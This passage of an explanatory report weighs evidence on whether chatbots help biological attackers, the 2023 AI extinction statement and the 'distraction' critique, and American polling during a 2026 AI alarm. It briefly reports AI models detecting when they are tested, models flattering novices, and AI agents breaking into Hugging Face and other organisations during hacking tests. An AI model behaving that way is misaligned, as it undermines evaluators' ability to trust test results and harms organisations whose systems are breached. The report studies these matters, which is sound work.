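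Richard Moulange, of the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, explained the scoring of a written test in an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin. Experts scored about 22%, the best teams of experts about 40%, and OpenAI's best model about 45%. A question may have several correct answers, and an entrant who misses one gets no marks for that question, so an expert who scores 22% may know a good deal about the questions they got wrong. Moulange acknowledged that a written test cannot measure physical skills such as handling a pipette, but he said he still met security experts who called tacit knowledge a huge barrier and had never heard of the test.

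Developers now report their own models' scores on the test. One such report, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), states that the test measures relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish. The developer used only the 107 questions, out of 279, that need no images, so its score is not directly comparable with one from the full test.

### The precautions of 2025

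Companies acted before anyone knew whether chatbots would help a novice in a laboratory. In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3. Its own trials had found that AI notably helped novices plan how to acquire a biological weapon, and Zhang and colleagues say this contributed to the decision. They also note that earlier studies of such help sometimes had only eight to ten participants. The journalist Peter Bergen notes in CTC Sentinel (2026), a West Point journal on terrorism, that in July 2025 OpenAI announced new safeguards against requests about biological weapons.

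Both companies described these steps as precautions and said they had not established that their models crossed the relevant danger threshold. Acting without proof was reasonable by Price's principle, because proof might come only from an attack. But a legislator who heard that two leading companies had tightened their biological safeguards within three months could well have concluded that they had demonstrated the danger.

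### The laboratory trial

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported the largest test so far of whether chatbots help novices with practical work. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. They randomly gave 77 of them chatbots and the internet, and the other 76 the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They attempted five tasks that together model the work of producing a virus, and received instruction only in safety and in using chatbots. The chatbots' filters for dangerous requests were off, and the staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

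| | Chatbots and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence of three tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Rate that experts and superforecasters had predicted | 27% | 12% |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Before the trial, Hong and colleagues registered completion of the core sequence as their main measure. The chatbot group did slightly worse on it, but chance could easily explain the gap. The forecasters were wrong about both groups, especially about how much chatbots would help.

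So few people finished that Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. It estimated that chatbots make a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with chatbots cutting the success rate by a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half. The model gave an 85.5% probability that chatbots help at least a little. Its estimate for the whole sequence of three core tasks was only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. That is less than half the nearly threefold uplift that would result from multiplying 1.42 by itself for each task.

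Sceptical readers could cite the main result, along with two other findings: both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and chatbot users thought the chatbots less helpful by the end than in the second week. Even an effect at the top of the interval, 2.62, would be far from turning a beginner into an expert.

The trial measured success at single tasks with the laboratory and materials supplied, and nobody knows how that translates into the chance of an attack. Alarmed readers could still cite the 1.42, and that a larger share of the chatbot group reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. They could also argue that a small uplift matters when the possible loss is huge. If the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 100 million people were 1 in 1,000 and chatbots raised it by 42%, the expected loss would rise by 42,000 lives a year.

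The trial was also too small to settle much. Hong and colleagues calculate that if chatbots truly doubled the odds of finishing the core sequence, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. A reader who initially thought "no effect" and "doubled odds" equally likely, and then learned only that the difference was not significant, should be about 60% confident in "no effect". The trial therefore falls well short of proving that chatbots do not help.

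The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, was one of the trial's two funders, so outsiders should consider that it may have had an interest in the result. But the funders had no authority over the design, and registering the main measure in advance made it harder to choose a convenient one later.

### Models released since the trial

The novices in the trial started with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, and had GPT-5 only in the last weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate for the most advanced models, or for systems that connect chatbots to laboratory tools. They also note that newer systems built for biology make fewer errors of the kind that held participants back on one of the core tasks. People may also learn to use chatbots better. But some obstacles may remain, because a better chatbot will not necessarily improve anyone's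 manual skill.

Zhang and colleagues, of Scale AI, SecureBio and other institutions, published a study the same month with seemingly contradictory results. Their novices answered questions and solved problems on a computer for up to 13 hours, and were 4.16 times as accurate with chatbots as without. On three of the four tests that experts had also taken, novices with chatbots beat experts who had only the internet. The two studies used several of the same models, so newer technology cannot explain the difference. More likely, chatbots help much more with problems on a computer than with work in a laboratory. Zhang and colleagues also found that the models working alone often beat the novices who were using them, so people might get more help from the models if they learned to use them better.

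Developers publish system cards describing the abilities and risks of many new models. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reviewed several in February 2026. In December, OpenAI had described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of being able to help novices cause severe biological harm. In its card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic called the model its strongest yet in biology and now based the stricter protections on abilities the model had demonstrated. But Anthropic wrote that it was "not sure" how the help a model gives in a test translates to the real world. When Anthropic and Google asked experts to try to plan an attack with their latest models, the models generally made the experts faster. The models tended to confuse novices, partly by flattering them and leaving out detail.

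These cards are the most current evidence, but outsiders can check little of it. Developers choose the tests and report on their own products, and Transformer notes that models increasingly detect when they are being tested, which makes their answers harder to interpret. In June 2026, according to CTC Sentinel, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind warned that some systems outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about technical laboratory procedures. The laboratory trial is a reason not to treat this claim about knowledge as a claim about attacks.

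### Lone novices, organised groups and states

Most of these tests measure whether a chatbot could help an untrained individual carry out an attack. Hersman and Nelson complain that companies and their advisers fixate on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and neglect states, terrorist groups, and chemical and explosive weapons. They argue that someone who uses AI to plan a chemical attack today may be rehearsing for a biological one, and that tests designed only to detect catastrophic threats would miss this warning sign. Companies lack the classified intelligence needed to study organised attackers, while governments lack the companies' data on suspicious users.

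Moulange told Wiblin that researchers study novices partly because undergraduates are cheap and plentiful. He expects people with some expertise to gain the most. In trials with PhD biologists, Anthropic found little uplift from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, meaningful uplift from Claude Opus 4, and enough from Claude Opus 4.5 to come close to the company's critical threshold.

Wiblin pictured the chance of success as an S-shaped curve that rises with expertise. In the invented example below, a chatbot triples everyone's odds of success.

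| Attacker | Chance of success without AI | With AI | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.2 |
| Skilled group | 30% | 56% | 26 |
| State programme | 95% | 98% | 3 |

The skilled group gains by far the most, but the total risk also depends on how many people try. If a thousand novices tried for every skilled group that did, the novices would add two expected successes and the skilled group about a quarter of one. Concentrating on novices could therefore be right, but only if many of them would try.

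How much danger states pose is also disputed. Moulange considers their programmes deeply concerning and cites US government assessments that Russia, Iran and North Korea are pursuing biological weapons. CNAS (2024), an American think tank, judged large attacks by states unlikely in the near term because the weapons are unwieldy and imprecise. Al Mauroni, a sceptic, asks why a state pursuing biological weapons would need AI to invent one when older ones would serve. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, he also challenges those who warn about terrorists to name an existing group with both the ability and the intention to do this.

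### Ability and motive

Terrorists have almost never used biological weapons. The Center for Security Policy Studies' *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Facilitating Access to Biological Threats* cites a database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, of which 36, or about 1 in 5,800, involved a biological weapon. In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Abi Olvera draws on interviews with experienced laboratory professionals to explain why. Biological weapons are hard to make, and an attacker cannot aim a virus, time it or easily protect their own side. Guns and bombs are cheaper and more predictable. Bergen compares Omar Mateen, who had no terrorist training and killed 49 people in an Orlando nightclub, with Bruce Ivins, a leading US biological weapons researcher whose anthrax letters killed five.

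Amodei's reply, which Transformer quotes from his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, is that attacks have been rare because the people who want to kill millions are seldom the people who can. AI could give the ability to malicious but otherwise average people. To see how much this might matter, imagine a country of 300 million where 300 people would kill millions if it were easy, and 30,000 have the skills to make a dangerous pathogen. If skill and malice are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is

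300 × 30,000 ÷ 300,000,000 = 0.03.

If AI gave the skills to 3 million people, the expected number would be 3. Neither input is well known. Two experts whom Olvera consulted estimated how many Americans have the resources to misuse viral genomes. Their figures ranged from tens of thousands to fewer than a hundred once they took expertise into account.

Olvera's argument is mainly about the 300. She points out that AI also makes bombs, chemical weapons and cyberattacks easier, so a murderous person with a chatbot still has little reason to choose a virus. Transformer adds that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine every year, and hardly any of these people have attacked anyone. That suggests few people with the ability have the motive. It is weaker evidence about people without the ability, since those who spend years qualifying for a career in science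 may be unusually unlikely to throw it away on mass murder.

Some groups have had the motive but lacked the ability. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with hundreds of millions of dollars and trained scientists, released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995 and killed only 13 people, by Bergen's count. The Islamic State controlled a population larger than New York City's and never got beyond crude chemical weapons. Amodei is right that a lack of ability has stopped some attackers, but money and scientists did not make up for it in Aum Shinrikyo's case, and a chatbot might not either.

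Bergen also recalls the last time American officials acted on claims about terrorists and such weapons that the public could not check, the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The weapons did not exist, and the war killed some 200,000 Iraqi civilians. He still takes the AI warning seriously, partly because it comes from industry leaders rather than politicians. But industry leaders have interests too, since such a warning can advertise their products.

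Some precautions are worth taking whichever side is right. Two of the experts in Transformer's article think most of the best ways to reduce biological risk have little to do with AI. One of the article's main recommendations is to screen orders for synthetic DNA, which the MIT paper had also proposed in 2023. President Biden ordered research groups with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen, but President Trump rescinded the order before the rule took effect. His administration then missed its own deadline for a replacement. In February 2026, according to Transformer, no American buyer had to use a company that screened its orders, although two senators had just introduced a bill to require screening.

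## The 2023 statement on extinction from AI and the charge of distraction

Dario Amodei signed a public statement about the threat of extinction from AI two months before he told senators that a threat to all of humanity was too abstract for policymakers to approach directly. The statement and an earlier open letter brought the idea of extinction from AI to a wide public in the spring of 2023. Critics replied that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing.

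### An open letter and a single sentence

The Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), published in March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. It cited risks ranging from propaganda and lost jobs to the loss of control of civilisation. It also asked for independent audits, watermarks on AI-generated material and liability for harm. Anyone could sign, and the institute's website now shows 31,810 signatures. Fortune (2023) listed Elon Musk, Apple's cofounder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two AI companies among the first 1,100 signatories.

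On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Goudarzi (2023) reported that more than 350 other researchers, executives and professionals had signed.

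### Signatures in place of an argument

The statement contains no argument, probability, date or policy proposal, so the signatories had little to disagree about. Someone could sign it whether they put the chance of extinction at 1% or 50%. Readers can check only who signed. Of Goldman's five kinds of evidence, the statement provides the credentials and the number of signatories, but not the arguments, which most readers could not have judged anyway.

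The statement also had a purpose among experts. Its preamble, quoted in AlterNet's *Scientists and tech leaders sign open letter*, explains that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that the statement should "create common knowledge" of how many experts share them. A worried researcher may keep quiet for fear of looking foolish. Once Hinton and Bengio have signed, that researcher knows that eminent colleagues are worried too, and that everyone else knows it. Outsiders should therefore be careful when interpreting the warnings that followed, because some may have come from people who had believed the same thing for years and now felt safe saying so. Those warnings would add expert testimony but no new evidence of danger.

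A list of signatures also leaves out everyone who read the text and declined to sign. In a field of 7,000 people, 350 signatures would be 5%, and the list would look the same whether the other 95% disagreed, were indifferent or never received an email. The press release does mention that leaders from Meta had not signed. When a list is very long, a layperson can learn nothing from most of the names. The Future of Life Institute's September 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence has 134,015 signatures, but those of a few dozen specialists are better evidence about the technology than all the rest.

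Readers who rely on authority also need to know exactly what the authorities endorsed, and that the signatures are real. The press release has the headline "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". The signatories had agreed only that reducing the risk should be a priority alongside nuclear war, and someone could agree with that while thinking the risk much smaller than that of nuclear war. The Future of Life Institute admits in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that pranksters added false names to the pause letter before its official release. The Center for AI Safety confirmed each signatory of the extinction statement by email or in person.

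### Company signatories

A warning is more credible if it goes against the speaker's interests, and a chief executive who says that his industry's product might kill everyone seems to be acting strongly against his own. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, point out that tobacco and energy executives typically played down the dangers of their products.

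Critics doubted that the warning required AI companies to give anything up. An article in The Wire Science asks why "Dr Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork", and suggests that drawing attention to a hypothetical threat takes far less sacrifice than dealing with the harms AI already causes. In a June 2023 editorial that Price quotes, *Nature* went further and argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms because it "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry".

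People had already questioned the motives behind the pause letter. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute. *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, a blog post, argues that a pause would mainly have held back OpenAI while its competitors caught up. That suspicion does not apply to the May statement, since OpenAI's chief executive signed it.

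A layperson can deal with much of this by crossing out every signatory who has a stake in an AI company. The May list would still include Bengio; Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI; and Hinton, who had left Google that month to criticise it freely. Price argues that decision-makers should ignore attacks on the motives of people who raise an alarm, unless the attacks bear on the credibility of their advice. By that test, the suspicion is a fair reason to discount Sam Altman's signature but not Bengio's.

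### The charge in its proponents' own words

The worry about distraction is older than either text. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* reports interviews with specialists who thought that stories of superintelligence might distract the public from pressing issues. One said that vivid thought experiments are easy to talk about but don't necessarily show where the greatest risk lies.

The fullest reply to the pause letter came from people it cited. The letter's first reference is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 critique of language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others. In a response that the DAIR Institute (2023) published nine days after the letter's official date, they welcomed some of its recommendations, such as watermarking. But they objected that the letter directed attention to imaginary "powerful digital minds" and addressed none of the ongoing harms,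 which they listed as the exploitation of workers and theft of data, a flood of synthetic media that reproduces oppression, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also warned that people who picture AI as an agent with intentions of its own may blame the machine for what a company chose to build.

"Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," another of the paper's authors, Margaret Mitchell, told Reuters.

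The letter mentions propaganda and jobs, and the institute answered that present and future harms are "not mutually exclusive challenges". That answer misses part of the objection, because two problems can both deserve attention and still compete for it. The full charge would be that the public and its representatives have limited attention for the dangers of AI, and that talk of extinction, which is vivid and supported by famous people, takes some of that attention away from present harms. On this view, laws and money go to the problems that get attention, so legislators consult company executives about future machines while workers, artists and people wronged by biased software wait for protection.

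Calling this a distraction also assumes that the attention moves to something less important. Someone who believes there is a 5% chance of extinction could accept every step above and still consider the shift an improvement. The evidence below is only about whether attention shifts. Whether a shift would be bad depends on the size of the risk, which is disputed.

### Limited worry and limited attention

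In July 2023, four AI and neuroscience researchers, including Blake Richards, wrote in the magazine *Noema* that a whole society can end up focusing on one thing, because people and institutions have finite attention and people take cues from each other about what deserves it. They were mainly concerned that a focus on extinction from AI would draw attention away from problems outside AI, such as climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

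Psychologists have a related hypothesis, the finite pool of worry, which Elke Weber applied to climate change in a 2006 article. According to this hypothesis, people can only worry so much, so when they become more worried about one danger they become less worried about others. Covid-19 was a severe test because, if worry were strictly limited, a pandemic that closed schools and filled hospitals should have reduced concern about the climate.

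Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed 1,858 people in the United Kingdom in April 2019 and again in June 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, and reported in *PNAS* that they found little evidence of declining concern about climate change. Respondents considered it a bigger threat than Covid-19. But when Smirnov and Hsieh counted Twitter posts from 2019 to 2021, they found fewer about climate change when Covid-19 cases and deaths were higher. The two results are consistent if people kept worrying about the climate but talked about it less. A new threat seems to reduce discussion of other threats more than it reduces worry about them, presumably because a person who is writing about one subject is not writing about another.

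The amount of conversation about AI need not be fixed, though. Suppose the dangers of AI take up 1% of the news, all of it about present harms. Warnings of extinction then raise the total to 3%, a quarter of it about extinction. Present harms now take up 2.25% of the news, more than twice as much as before, even though their share of the coverage of AI's dangers has fallen from 100% to 75%. The added coverage has displaced news about subjects other than AI, as the *Noema* writers feared. The charge that extinction takes attention from AI's present harms therefore needs evidence about attention to those harms in particular.

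### An experiment with headlines

The best direct evidence about individuals comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, in samples balanced by gender and political views. Some participants read five headlines with short lead texts about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in how they were written.

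Participants then rated what AI is capable of causing, how likely various outcomes are in the next ten years, and how significant each would be if it happened. The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines, with p-values in brackets. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the p-values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant.

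| Rating | Study 1: 3,000 Americans | Study 2: 1,500 Americans, 1,500 Britons | Study 3: 4,800 Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1 to 5) | +0.28 (under 0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 (under 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

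The headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In Study 3, which repeated the question on a ten-point scale, the effect was 0.31 and no longer significant after adjustment. For immediate harms, five of the six effects in the table are positive. The exception, in Study 2, is the only result that supports the distraction charge, but it narrowly missed significance and did not reappear in the larger Study 3. A rough average of the two studies' results, weighted by sample size, is a fall of 0.09 on a ten-point scale, which would be very small even if it were real.

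Hoes and Gilardi conclude that extinction narratives do not reduce concern about immediate harms. Their more guarded wording, that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, describes the table better, because a nonsignificant result does not prove that an effect is zero. Still, the numbers do not show the large and reliable fall in concern that a critic might have expected.

In all groups, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones and thought AI was more capable of causing them. They rated the potential impact of the two about equally, as if the end of humanity mattered about as much as misinformation or biased decisions. They evidently weren't using the scale to compare the size of losses, so a small change on it is weak evidence of their priorities.

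Participants rated each danger separately, so they did not have to choose between them. In the earlier studies, Hoes and Gilardi also collected rankings and offered participants a petition, both closer to a real choice, but the article focuses on the ratings. Participants also answered after reading five headlines once, whereas the critics had in mind months of coverage.

A larger limitation is that the experiment studied individuals rather than institutions. Survey participants can rate every danger ten out of ten, but an editor has one front page, a legislative committee has a limited number of days for hearings, and a foundation has to divide a budget. A survey of the public cannot show how editors, committees and foundations choose. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism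 in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, counts the experiment as evidence against distraction in individuals but treats agenda-setting, funding and regulation as open questions.

### Which dangers of AI the news covered

Newsrooms are the easiest of these institutions to study, because they publish what they decide. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024 and used the language model GPT-4o to find and classify the negative effects of AI that each article described. The final set had 16,312 articles from 27 countries, and an article could count in more than one category.

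| Kind of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as sexual images made without consent | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Extinction did not dominate the news about AI. Discrimination appeared in 13% of the articles and privacy in 13.6%. Even if every article on existential risk had replaced one on present harms, the loss would have been roughly one article in fourteen. Critics concerned about environmental harm have more cause for complaint, because it appeared in about a quarter as many articles as existential risk.

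The figures are approximate. Two of the researchers classified 1,060 effects by hand and found that GPT-4o had put about 15% of them in a plainly wrong category. The researchers therefore reported only the six of the twelve categories in which the model had found at least 70% of the relevant cases. They could not retrieve most of the articles they had identified, often because of paywalls, so the sample may underrepresent newspapers that charge readers. The count also gives the same weight to a front-page story about the end of humanity and a brief item on page 20. The shares cover the whole period, so they cannot show whether coverage of present harms fell after May 2023.

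Internet searches give some idea of how attention changed. Grunewald compared indicators in 2023, and Swoboda and colleagues rely partly on that comparison. It found that public interest in most organisations and researchers working on present harms stayed about the same or rose after the spring's warnings. Searches for "AI ethics" rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity usually varies).

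Grunewald also built a statistical model to separate the effect of interest in extinction from that of interest in AI generally. In this model, a rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk from AI reduced searches about copyright by 0.3 and searches about AI ethics by 0.1. It increased searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, by 0.3. Most other effects were hard to distinguish from zero. Grunewald considers the model weak evidence because it assumes that nothing outside it drove interest in both subjects. People also search for copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI.

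### Laws, summits and grants

A shift in public attention would have set back efforts to address present harms only if governments and funders had shifted their attention too. The US government did not clearly do so. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as larger dangers. Swoboda and colleagues recount that in 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models.

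The veto supports their case less than they suggest. It shows that fear of catastrophe did not decide the outcome, but legislators still spent time on the bill, and the charge of distraction is partly about time. Settling the matter would require knowing what the legislators would otherwise have worked on, which might have been another AI bill or something unrelated.

The AI Safety Summit that the British government held in November 2023 fits the charge better. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects close to existential risk, and the other covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said beforehand that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation. That is a reasonable division of labour unless those processes and governments fail to do the work, in which case it is a distraction. According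 to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords later called fears for human existence exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues.

Funding for work on AI's present harms also continued. In 2021 the Ford Foundation granted the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it granted the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Its yearly support for the DAIR Institute rose from about $330,000 to $550,000. That November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms, without saying over how long. Grants take months to arrange, so the August grants may have been decided before the warnings, and nobody knows how large they would have been if the warnings had not been made. Money for work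 on extinction risk came largely from other donors, whose choices a later section covers.

Swoboda and colleagues set out the distraction argument more formally. They list four effects that critics attribute to talk of extinction: more hype and investment, executives who dominate policy debates, companies that steer discussion towards the future, and politicians who legislate for the future. For each, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would draw attention from present harms. Investment in generative AI, for example, grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. They think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for that growth, since it would have both attracted investors and alarmed researchers. They conclude that the charge is largely unsupported but accept that some distraction is possible.

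This is a sound objection to critics who assert a cause without evidence. But a lack of evidence that executives gained influence from talk of extinction doesn't show that they didn't, and the paper doesn't measure who met whom before and after May 2023. Uuk also works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, and Grunewald works in AI governance and is closer to the people who worry about extinction. This doesn't make their evidence wrong, but it does mean that much of the case against the charge comes from one side of the dispute.

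### Where the charge still holds

The most direct test went against the claim that people who hear about extinction stop caring about present harms, and the climate evidence from the pandemic also counts against it. Extinction is also unlikely to have crowded other dangers out of the news about AI, since its share of that news was 7%. Critics have a stronger case about particular agendas with a fixed size, such as that of the British summit, although one event cannot establish a pattern.

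Talk of extinction can sometimes help efforts to reduce AI's present harms. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argue that the social and political damage AI does today could make other existential risks worse, which would give people who fear extinction a reason to fight that damage. Audits and liability rules can serve both aims, but other measures serve only one, and a regulator with a small staff would have to choose among them. Swoboda and colleagues mention removing biased and toxic material from a model's training data, which may do a lot for fairness but nothing to keep a much more capable system under control.

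Gebru, Bender and their colleagues' complaint about responsibility also remains unrefuted, mainly because nobody has tested it. Hoes and Gilardi asked participants how much they worried, but not whom they blamed or whom they wanted legislators to consult. Participants could have kept worrying about bias and job losses while coming to see AI as a force of its own and the heads of AI companies as the natural experts on it. Another experiment with headlines could test whether this happens.

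In the news sample, existential risk was most prominent in Europe and the Middle East, at 9% of articles, and least prominent in Africa, where 56% of articles covered societal risks. An international summit that devotes three of its four discussions of risk to catastrophe therefore reflects the interests of some regions more than those of others.

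## American public opinion during the AI alarm of 2026

Hoes and Gilardi's participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to human existence. Americans saw such headlines for months in the summer of 2026. That July, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed that its models had also breached three organisations during tests. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) recounts that in September several current and former Anthropic employees warned that AI could kill everyone. NDTV reported that one researcher had resigned before his equity vested. Dario Amodei then published an essay in favour of slowing AI development, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him.

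Outsiders could judge these events far more easily than the reasoning behind Ord's table. A break-in has a victim and a date, and a researcher who gives up equity to warn the public is probably not doing it for money. But outsiders would still need specialist knowledge to judge whether agents that can break into a company are a step towards machines that could end humanity.

The warnings quickly became political. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, were the main speakers at a forum in Washington on 15 September. Trump had dismissed the danger as "a hoax".

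### The share who fear for humanity

The news organisation Politico and the London research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online from 13 to 15 September. The table gives the results as The Blaze, a conservative outlet, reported them. "Left" and "right" refer to how respondents voted in the 2024 presidential election.

| Answer | All | Right | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% | 17% | 17% |
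| Significant risk that it will | 20% | 17% | 26% |
| Moderate risk that it will | 26% | 27% | 29% |
| Pause AI development | 48% | 44% | 58% |
| Continue AI development | 31% | 40% | 28% |

Politico, as quoted by Common Dreams, reported that 63% of Americans say AI could destroy humanity one day. That figure is the sum of the first three rows, and the mildest of those answers, "moderate", contributes the most. Only 37% thought the risk was significant or worse. Nobody knows what probability people had in mind when they called the risk moderate. One sceptic in the forecasting tournament's follow-up study considered a 1% risk high, so someone with a lower estimate than the tournament's experts could have counted towards the 63%.

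The 17% who thought destruction almost certain were far more pessimistic than Ord, whose estimate was 1 in 10. Some of them may really believe it. But members of the public gave the Forecasting Research Institute very different answers about extinction when it asked for odds instead of percentages, which is a reason not to treat a survey answer as a considered estimate.

At least 15% of respondents saw a moderate or greater risk to humanity but did not choose a pause, since 63% saw such a risk and 48% favoured a pause. Rivalry with China may explain some of this. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a poll of 2,051 adults, carried out with the polling firm YouGov from 16 to 18 September, in which most people thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. Very few wanted to stop AI completely, and slowing down was a more popular answer. International Business Times'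 *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026) likewise reported that more than half of Americans thought slowing AI development would be good. Some people who would reject a call to "pause" or "stop" AI seem willing to "slow" it.

A single poll in September can't show how the alarm changed public opinion without an earlier poll that asked the same question. In October, 62% of voters told Reuters/Ipsos that AI put humankind's future at risk, about the same share as in August 2025. Other surveys also suggest little change, but the evidence is less direct because their questions differed. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that around 60% of people in various polls between 2023 and 2025 were concerned about losing control of AI.

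The summer of 2026 was the most dramatic yet for AI danger, but it does not appear to have convinced many more people of that danger. It may still have strengthened existing fears. A yes-or-no question would not detect this in someone whose estimate of the chance of catastrophe rises from 5% to 30%, because they give the same answer both times.

### Extinction among other fears about AI

Most people in the CBS News poll worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use the models to harm others. Anyone who has received a fraudulent email can imagine the second kind of harm without a theory about what machines might want.

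Job losses are an even more common worry. dpa-AFX's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs To Technology* mentions a study by Bentley University and Gallup in which nearly eight in ten Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade. That is about twice the share in the Politico poll who saw a significant or near-certain risk to humanity. The comparison is rough because even a small fall in employment would count as a reduction in jobs, while the Politico poll's risk was the end of humanity.

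Fear for one's own job is less common but has grown. In Gallup's survey of 3–24 August, 27% of workers worried that technology could soon make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year, while their worries about layoffs and lower wages hardly changed. The summer's events may not explain the increase. An AI agent hacking a company is weak evidence about whether AI will replace most workers, and the same fear had already risen among college graduates from 8% in 2021 to 20% in 2023, as ChatGPT and similar tools appeared.

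The date of a survey can mislead in the same way. On 20 October, Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reported that Americans feared what AI might do to politics or the economy more than they feared climate change. The finding came from Chapman University's annual survey of fears, whose interviews took place from 7 to 21 April, according to the Greek site Gazzetta.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*. A reader that autumn could well have mistaken it for a result of the alarm. Of 1,221 adults, 51.9% were afraid or very afraid that AI would harm the political process, which put this fear third, behind government corruption and a new world war. AI had entered the top ten for the first time, but this was also the first year the survey asked specifically about fears of AI.

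The poll result most favourable to people who worry about losing control of AI comes from the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, which surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, Boston 25 News reported. About as many said the same of protecting workers, and most Democrats and Republicans agreed on both. Slightly fewer than half supported competing with China.

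"Human control" can mean several things, though. A person who wants a doctor to check a computer's diagnosis would support it, and so would Yudkowsky. One respondent, a Minnesota truck driver named Ron Theusch, told the Associated Press that his first concern was losing work to self-driving trucks. He also brought up the film *Terminator*, in which robots kill nearly everybody, and said that people relate to it, so he evidently had both fears.

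### AI as a reason to vote

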